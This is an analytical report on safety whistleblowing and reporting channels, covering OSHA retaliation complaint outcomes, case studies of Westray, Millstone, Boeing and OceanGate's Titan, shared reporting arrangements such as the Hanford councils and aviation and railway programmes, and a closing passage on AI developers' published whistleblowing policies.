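American workers who face retaliation for raising a safety concern can file a complaint under section 11(c) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act. The National Law Review calls the Act's protections against retaliation "some of the strongest" in federal labour law, but complainants seldom win a ruling.

The first obstacle is the 30-day limit for filing a retaliation complaint with OSHA. At the median organisation in NAVEX's data, an internal investigation of retaliation takes 35 days, so a worker who reports it internally, as the employer asks, and waits for the result will often miss the deadline. The worker also cannot file anonymously. *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, explains that OSHA needs a name because it has to investigate what the employer did to a particular person.

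OSHA first screens out complaints that do not meet the legal requirements. It then asks the employer to respond, lets the worker reply, interviews witnesses and sometimes arranges mediation. If it finds reasonable cause to believe the employer retaliated, government lawyers decide whether to sue (Conn Maciel Carey's *Proposed Changes to DOL’s Administration of Whistleblower Protections*). The table, based on OSHA figures, shows how the cases that passed screening ended.

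| Outcome under section 11(c) | Fiscal 2018 to 2023 | Fiscal 2023 alone |
|---|---|---|
| OSHA found merit | 105 (0.8%) | 12 (0.4%) |
| Settled | 3,443 (26.6%) | 675 (25.1%) |
| Dismissed | 6,966 (53.8%) | 1,550 (57.7%) |
| Withdrawn | 2,443 (18.9%) | 451 (16.8%) |
| Total | 12,957 | 2,688 |

OSHA counts both merit findings and settlements as positive outcomes, which gives a success rate of 27 per cent over the six years. Almost all of these outcomes were settlements, and the table doesn't show whether a worker got the job back or a small payment to drop the complaint. Where OSHA decided the case itself, it sided with the worker in about one case in 67. Strong cases are more likely to settle, so that rate understates how often complaints are justified. But workers whom OSHA turns down have few other options. Some of the other laws it enforces let workers take their case to a federal court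 if the government takes too long. Of the 114 cases closed in 2023 under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which covers corporate fraud, 12 moved to federal court this way, but none of the section 11(c) cases did.

Auditors have also given reasons to doubt the dismissals. The Labor Department's inspector general examined investigations from the year to October 2009 under section 11(c) and two other laws. About 80 per cent lacked at least one of eight essential elements, and OSHA had found merit in only 2 per cent of cases (Safety+Health's *OIG report criticizes OSHA’s whistleblower program*). An early GAO audit found that OSHA had no adequate way to check the quality of investigations. OSHA's records showed favourable outcomes in 21 per cent of cases, but the figure was closer to 19 per cent after auditors looked at the settlements. These audits are old, and the share of favourable outcomes is somewhat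 higher now. Still, when so many investigations are incomplete, a dismissal is weak evidence that no retaliation took place.

OSHA's outcome tables do not record how long cases took. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General (2020) warned that slow responses leave workers in emotional and financial difficulty while evidence and witnesses disappear. It recommended filling vacancies and sharing cases more evenly among investigators. Conn Maciel Carey, a law firm that advises employers, reports that OSHA's whistleblower programme shrank from 145 full-time employees in 2023 to 114 in 2025, while the number of cases it opened under all its laws rose to 3,352. New cases per employee rose from about 22 to 29.

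This protection would not reassure the worker in the earlier example, who expected to gain $300 from reporting and saw a 5 per cent chance of a dismissal costing $20,000. A 27 per cent chance of recovering three-quarters of the loss lowers the expected cost of reporting only from $1,000 to about $800. Someone with good evidence would have better odds than the average complainant. But a specialist told GAO that some people fear being shut out of their whole field more than losing one job. For them, $20,000 is far too low an estimate of the loss. OSHA can order an employer to give a neutral reference, but that may not help much in a field where everyone knows who complained.

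## Cases in which internal channels failed

Official inquiries can often trace one concern from the person who raised it to the final outcome, because investigators read internal files and question witnesses. Complaint statistics rarely allow this. The four cases below come from a coal mine, a nuclear power station, an aircraft manufacturer and a company that took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic.

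Inquiries are poor evidence of how often internal channels fail, because governments usually order them after something has gone badly wrong. Suppose 10,000 plants each receive a serious warning, and 2,000 ignore it. If disaster follows at one in 1,000 of the plants that ignore the warning and one in 8,000 of those that act on it, there will be two disasters after ignored warnings and one after a warning that was acted on. Inquiries would find an ignored warning behind two of the three disasters, even though four plants in five acted on theirs. They would not cover the 1,998 plants that ignored a warning and had no disaster. To estimate a failure rate, researchers would have to search the files of similar plants without a disaster just as thoroughly.

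Investigators also know that a disaster followed, so they can mistake an ambiguous memo for a clear warning. *The Westray Story* (Richard, 1997), the report of a judge's inquiry into a Canadian mine explosion, acknowledges that many of the incidents it describes might have seemed trivial at the time. Documents written before the disaster offer some protection against this hindsight, and against witnesses who later revise their views. Two officials who had sharply criticised Westray's plans in 1991 told the inquiry that they now thought they had exaggerated. Roberts (1996), in *Oral Submissions of the United Steelworkers of America*, replied for the miners' union that the officials had not withdrawn or amended their memos in almost five years.

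### Westray: a committee on paper and an unchecked order

The Westray coal mine in Nova Scotia officially opened in September 1991 and exploded on 9 May 1992, killing the 26 miners underground. Richard concluded that sparks from a cutting machine had most probably lit methane gas, and that the burning gas then set off coal dust throughout the mine. Coal mines normally prevent this by ventilating the tunnels to clear the gas and spreading powdered stone over the coal dust so that it cannot explode. Westray's ventilation was too weak to clear the gas, and volunteers spread the stone dust only occasionally, on overtime after illegal 12-hour shifts.

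The miners at Westray knew that conditions were dangerous, and some told their managers. The company's handbook stressed safety, and managers claimed an open-door policy. Richard found that workers soon realised nobody would act on their concerns. Managers responded to complaints with abuse, and reprimanded people who objected to using torches underground. Ham had expected supervisors to correct most faults in a mine, but Westray's foremen had little say in how the mine was run. Four senior managers made the decisions and usually rejected advice.

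The mine also had a joint safety committee, which Richard judged ineffective. Its members raised safety concerns, but management failed to respond. The miners' concerns therefore got through the first two stages, noticing and reporting, but did not lead to any proper investigation or repair.

Some miners quit. Others tried to form a union but lost a vote by 20 ballots in January 1992. A second union won enough support that spring but was officially recognized only after the explosion. According to Roberts, this left the miners with no union, no working committee and no sympathetic boss, so they depended entirely on government inspectors. His union had an interest in saying so, but Richard's findings on the committee and the inspectors support his account.

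The inspectors usually told the company when they were coming. Managers then accompanied them and helped choose the route, so miners could not talk to the inspectors openly. One miner, Carl Guptill, did complain to the inspectorate. Richard found that officials failed to investigate everything he had raised, relied on statements the company had prepared, and told the company who had complained. Someone then removed references to the complaint from the minutes of meetings. In the simple model of reporting, the inspectorate had raised *r*, the chance of retaliation, and lowered *p*, the chance of a fix. Richard thought the episode made it clear to the rest of the workforce that inspectors would not support them against management.

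The inspectors eventually acted on the coal dust. In September 1991 the company had promised plans for treating and sampling it, but never produced them. On 29 April 1992 the inspector Albert McLean ordered the managers, orally and then in writing, to clean up and treat the dust immediately. He returned to the mine on 6 May but did not go underground to check whether they had done so. The explosion happened three days later. Richard concluded that the explosion could not have happened if the company had obeyed the existing law on dust and ventilation. The inspectorate identified the right hazard and ordered the right repair, but failed at the last part of the fourth stage, checking that the repair had been made.

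Richard blamed much of this on Jack Noonan, the senior official responsible for occupational safety. Noonan thought that under the internal responsibility system, inspectors should mainly train and persuade, usually after workers or managers had asked for help. Richard considered this a distortion of the system as other provinces practised it. Tucker (1998) argues in *The Road from Westray* that Noonan's view was instead close to the mainstream one. A 1998 policy paper from Ontario, Richard's model province, also aimed to help workplaces "achieve self-reliance". Ontario inspectors had complained in 1986 that senior officials were obstructing enforcement, but an inquiry cleared the ministry because its conduct had to be consistent with the internal responsibility system.

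Tucker is persuasive about the general approach, but nothing in the internal responsibility system calls for officials to name a complainant or alter minutes. Inspectors who start with persuasion can also go further, and under Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, a company that had broken its promises for seven months should have faced more than persuasion by then. A lack of resources probably contributed too. According to Roberts, the mine inspectors had asked for another engineer, training in Westray's mining method and money for outside experts on roof control. The government refused each request and cut their staff.

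Richard and Tucker also disagree about whether safety pays. Richard wrote that managers had lost sight of the principle that "safe mining is good business". Tucker replied that if this were always true, the long record of deaths in coal mining would mean mine owners had been strangely incompetent for generations. Westray was behind schedule and could not deliver the coal it had promised, so stopping work to clean up had an immediate cost.

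The regulators ignored their own staff too. Robert Naylor, a geologist at the provincial Department of Natural Resources, which approved mine plans, said that Westray needed more geological work before it went ahead. Richard found that Naylor was right and criticised two senior colleagues for not addressing his concerns. In November 1991 the same two colleagues warned the department's deputy minister that the company was breaking the law by departing from its approved plan, and that it could lose its permit. According to Roberts, the mine manager then denied the criticisms and submitted new plans, which the department approved. A regulator's own internal channels can also fail, for similar reasons. In this case, they may have failed because the provincial government had lent money to the mine and strongly supported it.

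Richard recommended holding company directors and officers properly accountable for unsafe workplaces. He also opposed bonuses based only on output (Government of Nova Scotia). Westray had paid such bonuses. In 1998 prosecutors dropped the criminal case against two of the mine's managers, partly because nobody could establish exactly what had ignited the gas. Tucker thought this a poor excuse because there was strong evidence that illegal accumulations of gas and dust had caused the disaster. The public outcry later led to an amendment to Canada's Criminal Code, according to OHS Insider. Richard called enforcement the key to compliance but, as Tucker notes, made no specific recommendation to increase it.

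### Millstone: rebuilding an internal channel under orders

George Galatis was an engineer at Northeast Utilities, which ran the three reactors of the Millstone nuclear power station in Connecticut. In the early 1990s he objected to how one reactor handled its spent fuel, which stays hot and radioactive for years and must be kept in a cooled pool of water. The plant routinely moved the whole reactor core into the pool at refuelling, although its safety analysis covered this only as an exceptional event. Galatis doubted that the cooling system could handle the heat if something else went wrong.

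An investigation record from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) traces a spent-fuel concern through the company. The names of employees who raised concerns are blacked out, but the account appears to be about Galatis. The employee wrote to a senior manager that he was not satisfied with the company's responses and might go to the NRC. An independent review team might have satisfied him at that point. He later wrote that the company's task force was not addressing his concerns, and he took them to both the company's employee concerns office (the Nuclear Safety Concerns Program) and the NRC.

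This concern stopped at the third stage, investigation. The company had qualified staff and a special office for employees' concerns, but the people who assessed his objection worked for the managers whose practice he was questioning. An engineer in that position can keep writing to more senior people and never get an independent answer.

The outside regulator was also slow to act. A Connecticut council that studied the state's nuclear plants listed, among the problems it faced, the failure of both Northeast Utilities and the NRC to respond properly and in time to employees' concerns (State of Connecticut). The NRC then took much stronger action in August 1996, when it ordered independent checks on Millstone's design and the correction of technical faults. A separate review of employees' concerns found that the work environment and management failures were the main reasons problems kept recurring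 (NRC (1996)).

On 24 October 1996, the NRC ordered the company to meet two conditions before it could restart any of the reactors. NRC (1998) describes them:

1. The company had to submit a comprehensive plan for reviewing and settling employees' safety concerns, and for ensuring that employees could raise them without fear of retaliation.
2. It had to hire an independent third party to oversee how it carried out the plan.

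The NRC wanted what it calls a safety-conscious work environment, where managers encourage employees to raise concerns, review them promptly, give priority to the most serious, fix what needs fixing and tell the employee the result. A company with an excellent concerns office could still fail if engineers expected their own managers to punish them for using it.

The order gave the company a strong reason to cooperate, since an idle reactor earns nothing. The NRC set up a special office of about 30 people, which it expected to need for 18 to 24 months (NRC). It proposed a fine of $2.1 million, its largest up to then, and criticised the company for an arrogant management style and for discriminating against employees who reported safety lapses (Modern Power Systems). The company said it would not contest the fine.

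The staff recommended closing the order on employee concerns in January 1999 (Travers (1999), in *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight*). Commissioner Merrifield agreed, because the company had done what the order required and objective evidence showed improvement since Unit 3 restarted (NRC (1999)). He also relied on the company's plans for further independent audits. That was a sensible precaution, because the safety gains in Bangladesh's factories seemed to shrink after close monitoring ended.

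Millstone is the best evidence among these cases that an outside body can repair an internal channel, but it's hard to say which measure worked. The company changed its leaders and rebuilt its procedures for training, self-assessment and correcting faults during the same period. The head of Unit 2's recovery team named ineffective leadership as the root cause (Nuclear Engineering International). The repair also took more than two years of supervision at a single site, so few regulators could do the same for every company they oversee.

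### Boeing: doubts about Speak Up and a missing record

In 2020, after two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, the US Congress ordered an expert panel to examine safety at the company. The panel reported to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in February 2024. It found that employees responsible for checking Boeing's aircraft doubted they could raise problems without retaliation, and that there was a "disconnect" over safety between senior managers and other staff (Koenig (2024)). Interviewees also questioned whether the company's reporting systems, the best known of which is Speak Up, would keep communication open and protect the people who used them.

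Some of these doubts came from unit members, the Boeing employees who carry out part of the FAA's certification work on its behalf. Boeing had restructured the arrangement to give them more independence, and the panel thought it better than before. But managers could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings that determine who is furloughed first, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes* (2024). A unit member who fears a low ranking may hesitate both to report a problem and to refuse approval, in which case the internal channel and part of the FAA's external oversight fail together.

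The panel was already at work when an accident brought Boeing's safety culture back into the news (AviationPros' *FAA Panel Review Indicates Gaps in ‘Boeing’s Safety Journey’* (2024)). On 5 January 2024, a door plug, which fills an unused exit, blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents, found that Boeing workers had opened the plug for a repair during production and that someone had closed it without refitting the four bolts that secured it. Nobody had recorded the removal, so no inspector knew to check it. The board blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and oversight. It also criticised the FAA for failing to make Boeing correct repeated problems with its records of removed parts.

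In the door plug case, reporting failed at the first stage, noticing. The people who might have reported the missing bolts did not know about them, so they had no concern to raise through Speak Up. The board did not find that workers knew and kept quiet out of fear. Confusion is a more plausible link between the two investigations than fear. The panel found that Boeing's safety procedures and training kept changing, so employees did not always understand them, and a worker who is unsure which removals need a record may not make one.

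The panel began its review before the accident, so hindsight about the door plug probably influenced its findings less than it would those of an ordinary accident inquiry. But the interviews cannot show how many employees had suffered retaliation or how many had stayed silent.

The panel made 53 recommendations, 44 of them to Boeing alone. The FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) says that by September 2024 the agency had agreed with all of them and was tracking their completion. Completing a recommendation may still change little on the factory floor. The Bangladeshi buyers' records, for instance, included risk assessments that had never happened. A better test would be whether unit members say, in a survey that protects their identity, that they can now refuse an approval without losing pay.

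### Titan: a retaliation complaint with a safety warning inside

OceanGate took paying passengers to the Titanic in Titan, a submersible with a hull made partly of carbon fibre. David Lochridge, the company's director of marine operations, warned the chief executive, Stockton Rush, that the vessel was not safe. In January 2018 Lochridge put his concerns about the hull and its testing in a written report, and the company dismissed him. In June 2023 Titan imploded on a dive, killing Rush and the four other people on board.

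Making it easier to report would not have helped Lochridge, because he had already reached Rush, the one person who could have stopped the project. The warning also threatened Rush's plans, and OceanGate appears to have had no internal route that was both independent of Rush and powerful enough to overrule him. Other former employees told the US Coast Guard's investigators that the company put profits before safety and silenced critics (Michigan Public (2025)).

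The company also sued Lochridge. DredgeWire's *OceanGate Submersible Implosion Findings* (2025) calls this a SLAPP, a lawsuit meant to silence a critic, and says that the Coast Guard found a pattern of intimidation. In the simple model, a lawsuit increases *C*, the harm that retaliation does, even after the worker has lost the job. It also discourages colleagues from raising concerns if they had thought dismissal was the worst that could happen.

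Lochridge complained to OSHA in 2018 under the Seaman's Protection Act, which forbids retaliation against seamen who report safety problems. The Coast Guard's report criticised OSHA for not investigating promptly and the two agencies for coordinating poorly (Hawkinson, in *Titan sub disaster report latest*).

The complaint alleged that OceanGate had punished an employee, which OSHA had to investigate. It also warned about a vessel, and safety at sea is the Coast Guard's job. An agency that treats such a complaint only as an employment dispute can leave it in a queue for months, and if the parties settle, it may close the file without anyone having examined the danger. A simple remedy is to send the warning immediately to the agency that can inspect the hazard, whatever happens to the employment claim.

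The Coast Guard's investigators thought that proper follow-up on Lochridge's complaint might have led OceanGate to comply with regulations or abandon its Titanic dives (The Maritime Executive). The evidence hardly supports a stronger claim, because five years passed between the complaint and the implosion, and by the time of the fatal dive OceanGate had replaced the hull he criticised. His objections to the material and to the lack of independent testing still applied to the new hull. An inspector in 2018 could have forced the company to answer them, but the company could also have moved its operations or found a gap in the rules.

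The Coast Guard's report made 17 safety recommendations, several of which addressed weak coordination between agencies and gaps in international maritime policy (HSToday's *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation Releases Report on Titan Submersible Disaster*). Communication between OSHA and the Coast Guard had already improved by the time the report appeared. The report called for an industry working group and more federal requirements for submersibles. Some of what made Titan dangerous may have broken no clear rule, so Lochridge's warning was partly about lawful conduct.

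### Failures of the channel and failures of the backstop

| Case | Where the internal channel failed | What happened outside |
|---|---|---|
| Westray | Investigation and repair: managers dismissed what miners and committee members told them | Inspectors exposed a complainant, then ordered the right repair without checking it |
| Millstone | Investigation: the company assessed a challenge to its own practice | The NRC responded late, then made restart depend on independent oversight |
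| Boeing | Noticing, in the door-plug accident; willingness to report, in the panel's interviews | The FAA had not made Boeing correct repeated problems; it later tracked the panel's recommendations |
| Titan | The chief executive rejected the warning, and the company dismissed and sued the person who gave it | OSHA did not investigate in time and coordinated poorly with the Coast Guard |

A better internal channel would have made little difference at Westray or OceanGate, because the people at the top already knew about the concerns and had chosen not to act on them. Only somebody with power over those people could have helped. By contrast, a reliable record of the removed parts would probably have prevented Boeing's door plug accident without any whistleblower or outside investigation.

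Divided responsibility weakened outside oversight in two of the cases. In 1986, Nova Scotia moved its mine inspectors from the department that approved mine plans to the Department of Labour. Richard found that the two departments then hardly communicated, and that each assumed the other was covering the gaps. OSHA and the Coast Guard had a similar problem with Titan. Someone with a safety concern usually cannot tell which agency is responsible for which part of it, so the agencies have to settle that between themselves.

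Outside bodies also depended on the companies for much of what they knew. Westray's managers chose what inspectors saw, and Boeing's managers could influence the pay of people who did the FAA's checks. The NRC dealt with this at Millstone by requiring a third party with access to the plant, though the company hired and paid it. The NRC could make this arrangement work because it controlled the restart and had its own staff to watch both the company and the third party.

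The law was clearest at Westray, where a statute required the company to clear or treat coal dust and an inspector had ordered it in writing to do so. The miners remained unprotected because the inspector did not go back underground.

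## Cases in which a shared or protected channel settled concerns

Employers at an American nuclear site, at some airlines and railways, and in Bangladesh's garment industry have agreed to let people they do not control help decide how to handle safety concerns. Norwegian law goes further and lets a delegate elected by the workers stop dangerous work.

### The Hanford councils

The Hanford site in Washington State made plutonium for nuclear weapons until 1988, and contractors have since been cleaning it up for the US Department of Energy. It holds 56 million gallons of high-level nuclear waste in 177 underground tanks (Day 2014, *When the Whistle Didn't Blow*). By the early 1990s, disputes over whistleblowers at Hanford had led to court battles and years of bad publicity, and the state's environment agency asked the University of Washington to study the problem.

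*Filling in the Holes in Whistleblower Protection Systems* (Brock, 2013) describes the two councils that grew out of the study. The Hanford Joint Council ran from 1994 to 2003, and the Hanford Concerns Council revived the idea about two years later. Brock worked on the study and then chaired both councils, so he is well informed but not neutral.

The second council normally heard a case with three members from the company concerned, three from groups that speak for whistleblowers, three neutral members with no ties to Hanford, and a neutral chair. Nobody who had taken part in the dispute could sit on the case, and nobody who did sit on it could represent either side if it later went to court. A case went through five steps:

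1. The council decided whether to accept it. The concern had to be about safety, health or the environment, and the council turned away cases that another body could handle better.
2. The employee and the company agreed to cooperate, keep the matter confidential and pause any other proceedings. The employee kept the right to sue and could leave at any time.
3. The council calmed the dispute. It could move the employee temporarily, postpone an appraisal or hold off a dismissal.
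4. A subcommittee with at least one member from each group interviewed people and read documents. If it needed an expert, all three groups had to accept the choice.
5. The members had to agree unanimously on a recommendation, which then went to the company's president. The company had promised in advance to carry out any such recommendation except in rare circumstances, but the employee was free to refuse it.

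Most retaliation laws deal only with the employee's job. The council could also recommend changes to the equipment or procedure that had caused the concern, even if no one had broken a rule. The company's promise therefore made a fix more likely, and the third step reduced the risk of retaliation while the case was open.

By 2013 the two councils had received about 140 cases and accepted roughly half. According to their own records, they resolved every case they accepted. No company or employee had rejected a recommendation. Few settlements involved money. Brock observed that employees often asked for large sums at first, but reduced or dropped their demands as the council dealt with the original concern. Most employees went back to work, sometimes in a different job or with a mentor to ease their return, though in a few cases the conflict started again.

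The first council was also cheap. Its final report, as summarised by the University of Washington, put the average cost of its 40 cases at $62,000, compared with at least several hundred thousand dollars for most federal whistleblower cases. That figure is plausible, since an annual budget of $360,000 over eight years would come to about $72,000 per case if all of it went to casework.

Disputes that stayed outside the councils could go much worse. Walter Tamosaitis was the research and technology manager for a $12 billion plant meant to turn Hanford's tank waste into glass. Day follows his case through internal e-mails that came out in his lawsuit. In April 2010, the Energy Department warned the main contractor, Bechtel, that it could lose 80 per cent of a $6.3 million fee unless it solved a waste-mixing problem by 30 June. Tamosaitis kept listing problems he thought were unsolved. On 1 July,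 Bechtel's project manager wrote to the subcontractor that employed Tamosaitis, "Walt is killing us. Get him in your corporate office today." Tamosaitis had to leave the site the next day. He eventually settled for $4.1 million. King (2015) reports on his life afterwards in *Hanford Whistleblower Moving On With Life After Settling For $4.1 Million*.

The Energy Department was outside the company, but it was also the customer and wanted the plant finished. Its project director told Bechtel to use one of his messages as it saw fit to speed up staffing changes, and Day reads this as tacit permission to remove Tamosaitis. An outside body is a poor check on a company when it has its own stake in the deadline, and the councils' neutral members had no such stake.

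Even a worker who wins in the ordinary system can wait years. Walter Ford, another employee at the same plant, lost his job in November 2011. A judge ruled in 2015 that his whistleblowing had contributed to the layoff, according to Hanford Challenge (2023), the advocacy group that represented him. These two cases show the risks a company faced if it refused to take part in the councils, though not what the councils would have achieved for the same people.

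### What "resolved" meant at Hanford

The councils counted a case as resolved when both the employee and the company accepted the recommendation. That reasonably measures whether a dispute has ended, but not whether the hazard is gone. The perfect record also excludes the half of cases that the councils did not take. Some of the employees in those cases may have found help elsewhere, and others may have given up.

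An independent panel set up through the council reported on chemical vapours from the waste tanks in 2010, and the tank contractor adopted most of its recommendations. Brock writes that this effectively ended years of conflict. But by 2015, Hanford Challenge, a local union and the state were suing over the tanks. The site's unions also resorted to a "stop work" action, and in August 2016 the contractor signed an agreement with them about it that required workers among the older, single-shell tanks to breathe supplied air at all times. The contractor later agreed to test a system for capturing and treating the vapours. The council may well have settled individual complaints fairly, but stronger protection for everyone came after litigation and a halt to work.

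The arrangement also depended on the companies' continued consent. In March 2003, the contractor Fluor Hanford told the first council that it would leave and invest in its own internal safety efforts instead. The council lost its funding and closed, although by its own account it had never failed to resolve a case. Six chief executives had come and gone during its life, and the council had to win support again after each change. In its final report, the council also complained of middle managers who revealed employees' identities and of legal reviews that caused needless delay. The revived council did not cover the whole site, since only three of the four Energy Department contractors that Day studied took part.

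Brock acknowledges that companies would probably not have taken part if employees had not had legal rights or a threat of enforcement behind them. The whistleblowers' side knew how to use those rights. Tom Carpenter, a lawyer who had spent two decades at a national whistleblower organisation, co-founded the second council, according to Government Accountability Project's *'Hanford Challenge' a GAP Sponsored Project*. The councils therefore gave companies a quieter alternative to the court case they had reason to expect.

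### Immunity for honest mistakes in aviation

At Hanford, employees usually complained about somebody else's decision. Airlines also need pilots, mechanics and dispatchers to report their own mistakes, many of which nobody else would discover. A pilot who admits to breaking a rule could lose their licence, so both the airline and the regulator have to promise to protect people who report.

In an Aviation Safety Action Program, the airline, the FAA and usually the employees' union sign an agreement, and each appoints one member to a review committee. Suppose a pilot misreads an instruction and climbs 600 feet above the assigned altitude. Under a typical agreement:

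1. The pilot files a report, usually within 24 hours.
2. The committee checks whether the report qualifies. It excludes events that appear to involve crime, drugs, alcohol, deliberate falsification or intentional disregard for safety.
3. The three members look for the cause and try to agree on a response, such as extra training for the pilot or a clearer cockpit procedure. If they cannot agree on a possible violation, the FAA's member decides how the agency will handle it.
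4. The pilot completes any training the committee asks for. In return, the FAA does not fine the pilot or suspend the licence over the event. A pilot who refuses the training can lose this protection.

The exclusions deny immunity for recklessness, so a pilot who flew drunk cannot escape punishment by filing a form the next morning. But the line between a mistake and intentional disregard for safety is sometimes unclear, and people who report have to trust the committee to draw it fairly, which is easier because the union has a seat on it.

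The FAA's promise does not determine what the airline may do. By the end of 2008, pilots' programmes had lapsed at American, Delta and Comair after disputes between the unions and the airlines, largely over company discipline. American's had been the country's first. Pilots still had the legal right to report hazards, but reporting their own errors became riskier without an agreement. The FAA, the airline and the union all had to keep consenting, so a breakdown between any two of them could close the channel, much as Fluor's withdrawal closed the first Hanford council.

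The Department of Transportation's inspector general audited the programmes in 2009 and called them potentially valuable, but said that unclear FAA guidance had allowed inconsistent use and possible abuse, and that the FAA was doing too little to look for national trends in the reports. National trends matter because an airline can retrain one pilot after an altitude error, but it may take someone who sees many airlines' reports to notice that a badly designed procedure keeps causing the same error.

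### Close calls on the railways

American railways have a similar system for close calls, events that could have caused an accident but did not. An outside agency, currently NASA, receives each report and removes identifying details. A team from the union, the railway and the Federal Railroad Administration then studies the event and recommends changes. Reporting a qualifying event protects workers from discipline by the railway and penalties from the regulator. Because the team does not know who made the report, it cannot order that person to retrain and has to concentrate on causes such as confusing signals or poor procedures.

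The trial began in 2007, and the regulator paid for evaluators to follow it. At one site, the midterm evaluation found that the railway moved 31 per cent more cars between incidents than before, or had about 24 per cent fewer incidents per car moved. The evaluators also found better relations between workers and managers and fewer disciplinary cases.

This is stronger evidence than the Hanford councils' record, because the evaluators measured incidents rather than only whether people were satisfied with the outcome. But the sites were not chosen at random, and the managers who agreed to try the system may have been making other improvements. Staff at the trial sites also knew that evaluators were watching. The 24 per cent fall at one site is encouraging, but it is not a reliable estimate of the system's effect elsewhere.

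### Complaints with customers behind them

Garment workers in Bangladesh could not expect much help from a regulator, so unions and foreign buyers created another source of pressure through a safety agreement called the Accord. More than 200 clothing companies signed it, and it covered about 1,600 factories. Workers in those factories and their representatives could complain about safety to the Accord's staff, who kept the complainant's name from the factory if asked. Engineers or other specialists then investigated.

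If the complaint was justified, the Accord told the factory what to fix and by when. It could also require the factory to reinstate a worker it had punished for complaining. A factory that refused to cooperate received warnings, and if it still refused, all the signatory companies had to stop buying from it. A similar threat backed the Bangladeshi committee trial, but the Accord's threat supported an outside channel that workers could use directly.

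In 2020 the RMG Sustainability Council took over the Accord's work in Bangladesh, including the complaints system. Factory owners, foreign brands and unions share its board equally. Factory owners had no vote in the original Accord, so complainants now depend more on a body that includes the people they are complaining about. The owners' involvement may help get repairs done, or it may make investigators more cautious.

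The Accord published a list of complaints and their outcomes. Many were about wages, leave or other matters outside its safety mandate, so the total number of complaints is a poor measure of how dangerous the factories were. Because the list is public, unions and researchers can challenge particular outcomes, which they could not do with the Hanford councils' confidential files. But the list covers only people who complained, and the organisation that handled the complaints also recorded the results.

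### Stopping the work before settling the argument

All of these arrangements take time to reach an answer, and the work may continue meanwhile. Under Norway's Working Environment Act, an elected safety delegate can halt work on their own authority if there is an immediate danger to workers' life or health and halting work is the only way to avert it. The delegate must tell the employer at once and may stop only as much work as necessary. The work stays stopped until the employer removes the danger or the Labour Inspection Authority decides whether it can continue.

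Under the Act, the delegate is also not liable for the employer's losses. Without that rule, a delegate who stopped a production line because of an honest mistake might owe far more than a year's pay, and hardly anyone would use the power. Ontario generally lets work continue while the two sides disagree, but the Norwegian rule puts the cost of delay on the employer, which gives the employer a reason to want the inspector there quickly.

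The power to stop work would have been useful at Westray, where production continued despite the inspector's order on coal dust. It would be less useful against a danger that may take years to appear, such as silicosis, or one that threatens customers instead of workers. Few stoppages, like few reports, could mean either that a workplace is safe or that workers are afraid to act.

### What the arrangements have in common

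| Arrangement | Who shares control with management | What makes the employer act | What protects the person who speaks up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanford councils | Whistleblowers' advocates and neutral members | A promise to carry out unanimous recommendations, with lawsuits as the alternative | Interim measures such as a delayed dismissal; the right to sue remains |
| Airline programmes | The union and the FAA | The agreement, backed by the FAA's power to enforce safety rules | No FAA penalty for a qualifying mistake |
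| Railway close calls | The union and the railway regulator | The agreement; the review team itself only recommends | Confidentiality and protection from discipline |
| Bangladesh Accord | The Accord's staff, who answer to unions and foreign buyers | The loss of all signatory customers | Confidentiality and reinstatement |
| Norwegian delegates | The elected delegate, then the inspectorate | Work stays stopped | No liability for the employer's losses |

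None of the five arrangements gives the reporter's manager the final say over both the danger and the reporter's protection. The arrangements can also address concerns about lawful conduct. A Hanford subcommittee could recommend a better procedure, and a Norwegian delegate can stop dangerous work without proving that it breaks a rule.

They differ more on secrecy. Brock argues that confidentiality made Hanford's managers more candid, because they could admit mistakes without giving evidence to an opponent. Confidentiality also kept cases out of the news once the council had accepted them, so outsiders could not check whether the company had fixed the hazard. Publishing the hazard, the recommended repair and the completion date, but not names or interviews, would keep most of the candour. At a small site, even that might reveal who had complained.

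### How much independent evidence there is

Much of the favourable evidence comes from the people who ran these arrangements, and the Energy Department's other channels show why that is a problem. GAO's *Whistleblower Protections Need Strengthening* (2016) found that independent reviews of how free workers felt to raise concerns at the department's sites used sound methods and identified problems, while many of the contractors' self-assessments used flawed and inconsistent methods and made the environment look more open than it was. The report recommended that the department carry out independent assessments, and the department accepted five of its six recommendations.

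GAO did not evaluate the Hanford councils, so its findings do not show that their records were wrong, but it found that contractors in the same industry, working for the same customer, tended to rate themselves more favorably than independent reviewers did. The auditors also looked at 87 whistleblower cases from ten sites. The Center for Public Integrity's *Nuclear weapons contractors repeatedly stifle whistleblowers, auditors say* reports that the department often sent complaints back to the contractor, which could expose the complainant. Workers who had gone outside to avoid their employer could therefore have their complaints handled by that employer anyway.

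Day's research is more independent than Brock's. She interviewed workers, managers and regulators and read the companies' internal correspondence, although she thanks Brock for introducing her to the site and helping with the project. She gives good reasons to distrust the ordinary channels at Hanford, including workers' complaints that the department went straight to their line managers. She does not test whether the council's recommendations made the site safer.

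Independent evaluation answers the objection about self-reporting best for the railways, where incidents fell at the site evaluators studied. It answers the objection only partly for the airlines, where auditors found weaknesses as well as promise. The objection that the organisations volunteered remains, because a company that agrees to share decisions with a union and a regulator is probably easier to work with than one that refuses. A staggered trial like the one in Bangladesh's factories would be a fairer test, but it would still leave out companies that never apply.

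After a freight train carrying hazardous chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, in February 2023, all the largest American freight railways promised to join the close-call system. More than a year later, only Norfolk Southern and BNSF had joined, and only in trials at a few sites. The industry mainly objected that workers might use the system to avoid discipline for repeated or already known mistakes.

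## What AI developers' reporting policies promise

A written reporting policy is evidence of how a company designed its channel, but it isn't evidence that the channel works well. Westray's handbook stressed safety, and some of the Bangladeshi factories had safety committees that had never met.

By June 2026, only two frontier developers (companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models) had published a whistleblowing policy. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, did so in October 2024 after a damaging public row over its non-disclosure agreements, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, followed in December 2025. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) is a nonprofit that advises AI staff who want to raise concerns and campaigns for companies to publish their policies. Its *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing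 Policy* (2025) credits Anthropic with being the first to publish without pressure from a scandal or a regulator.

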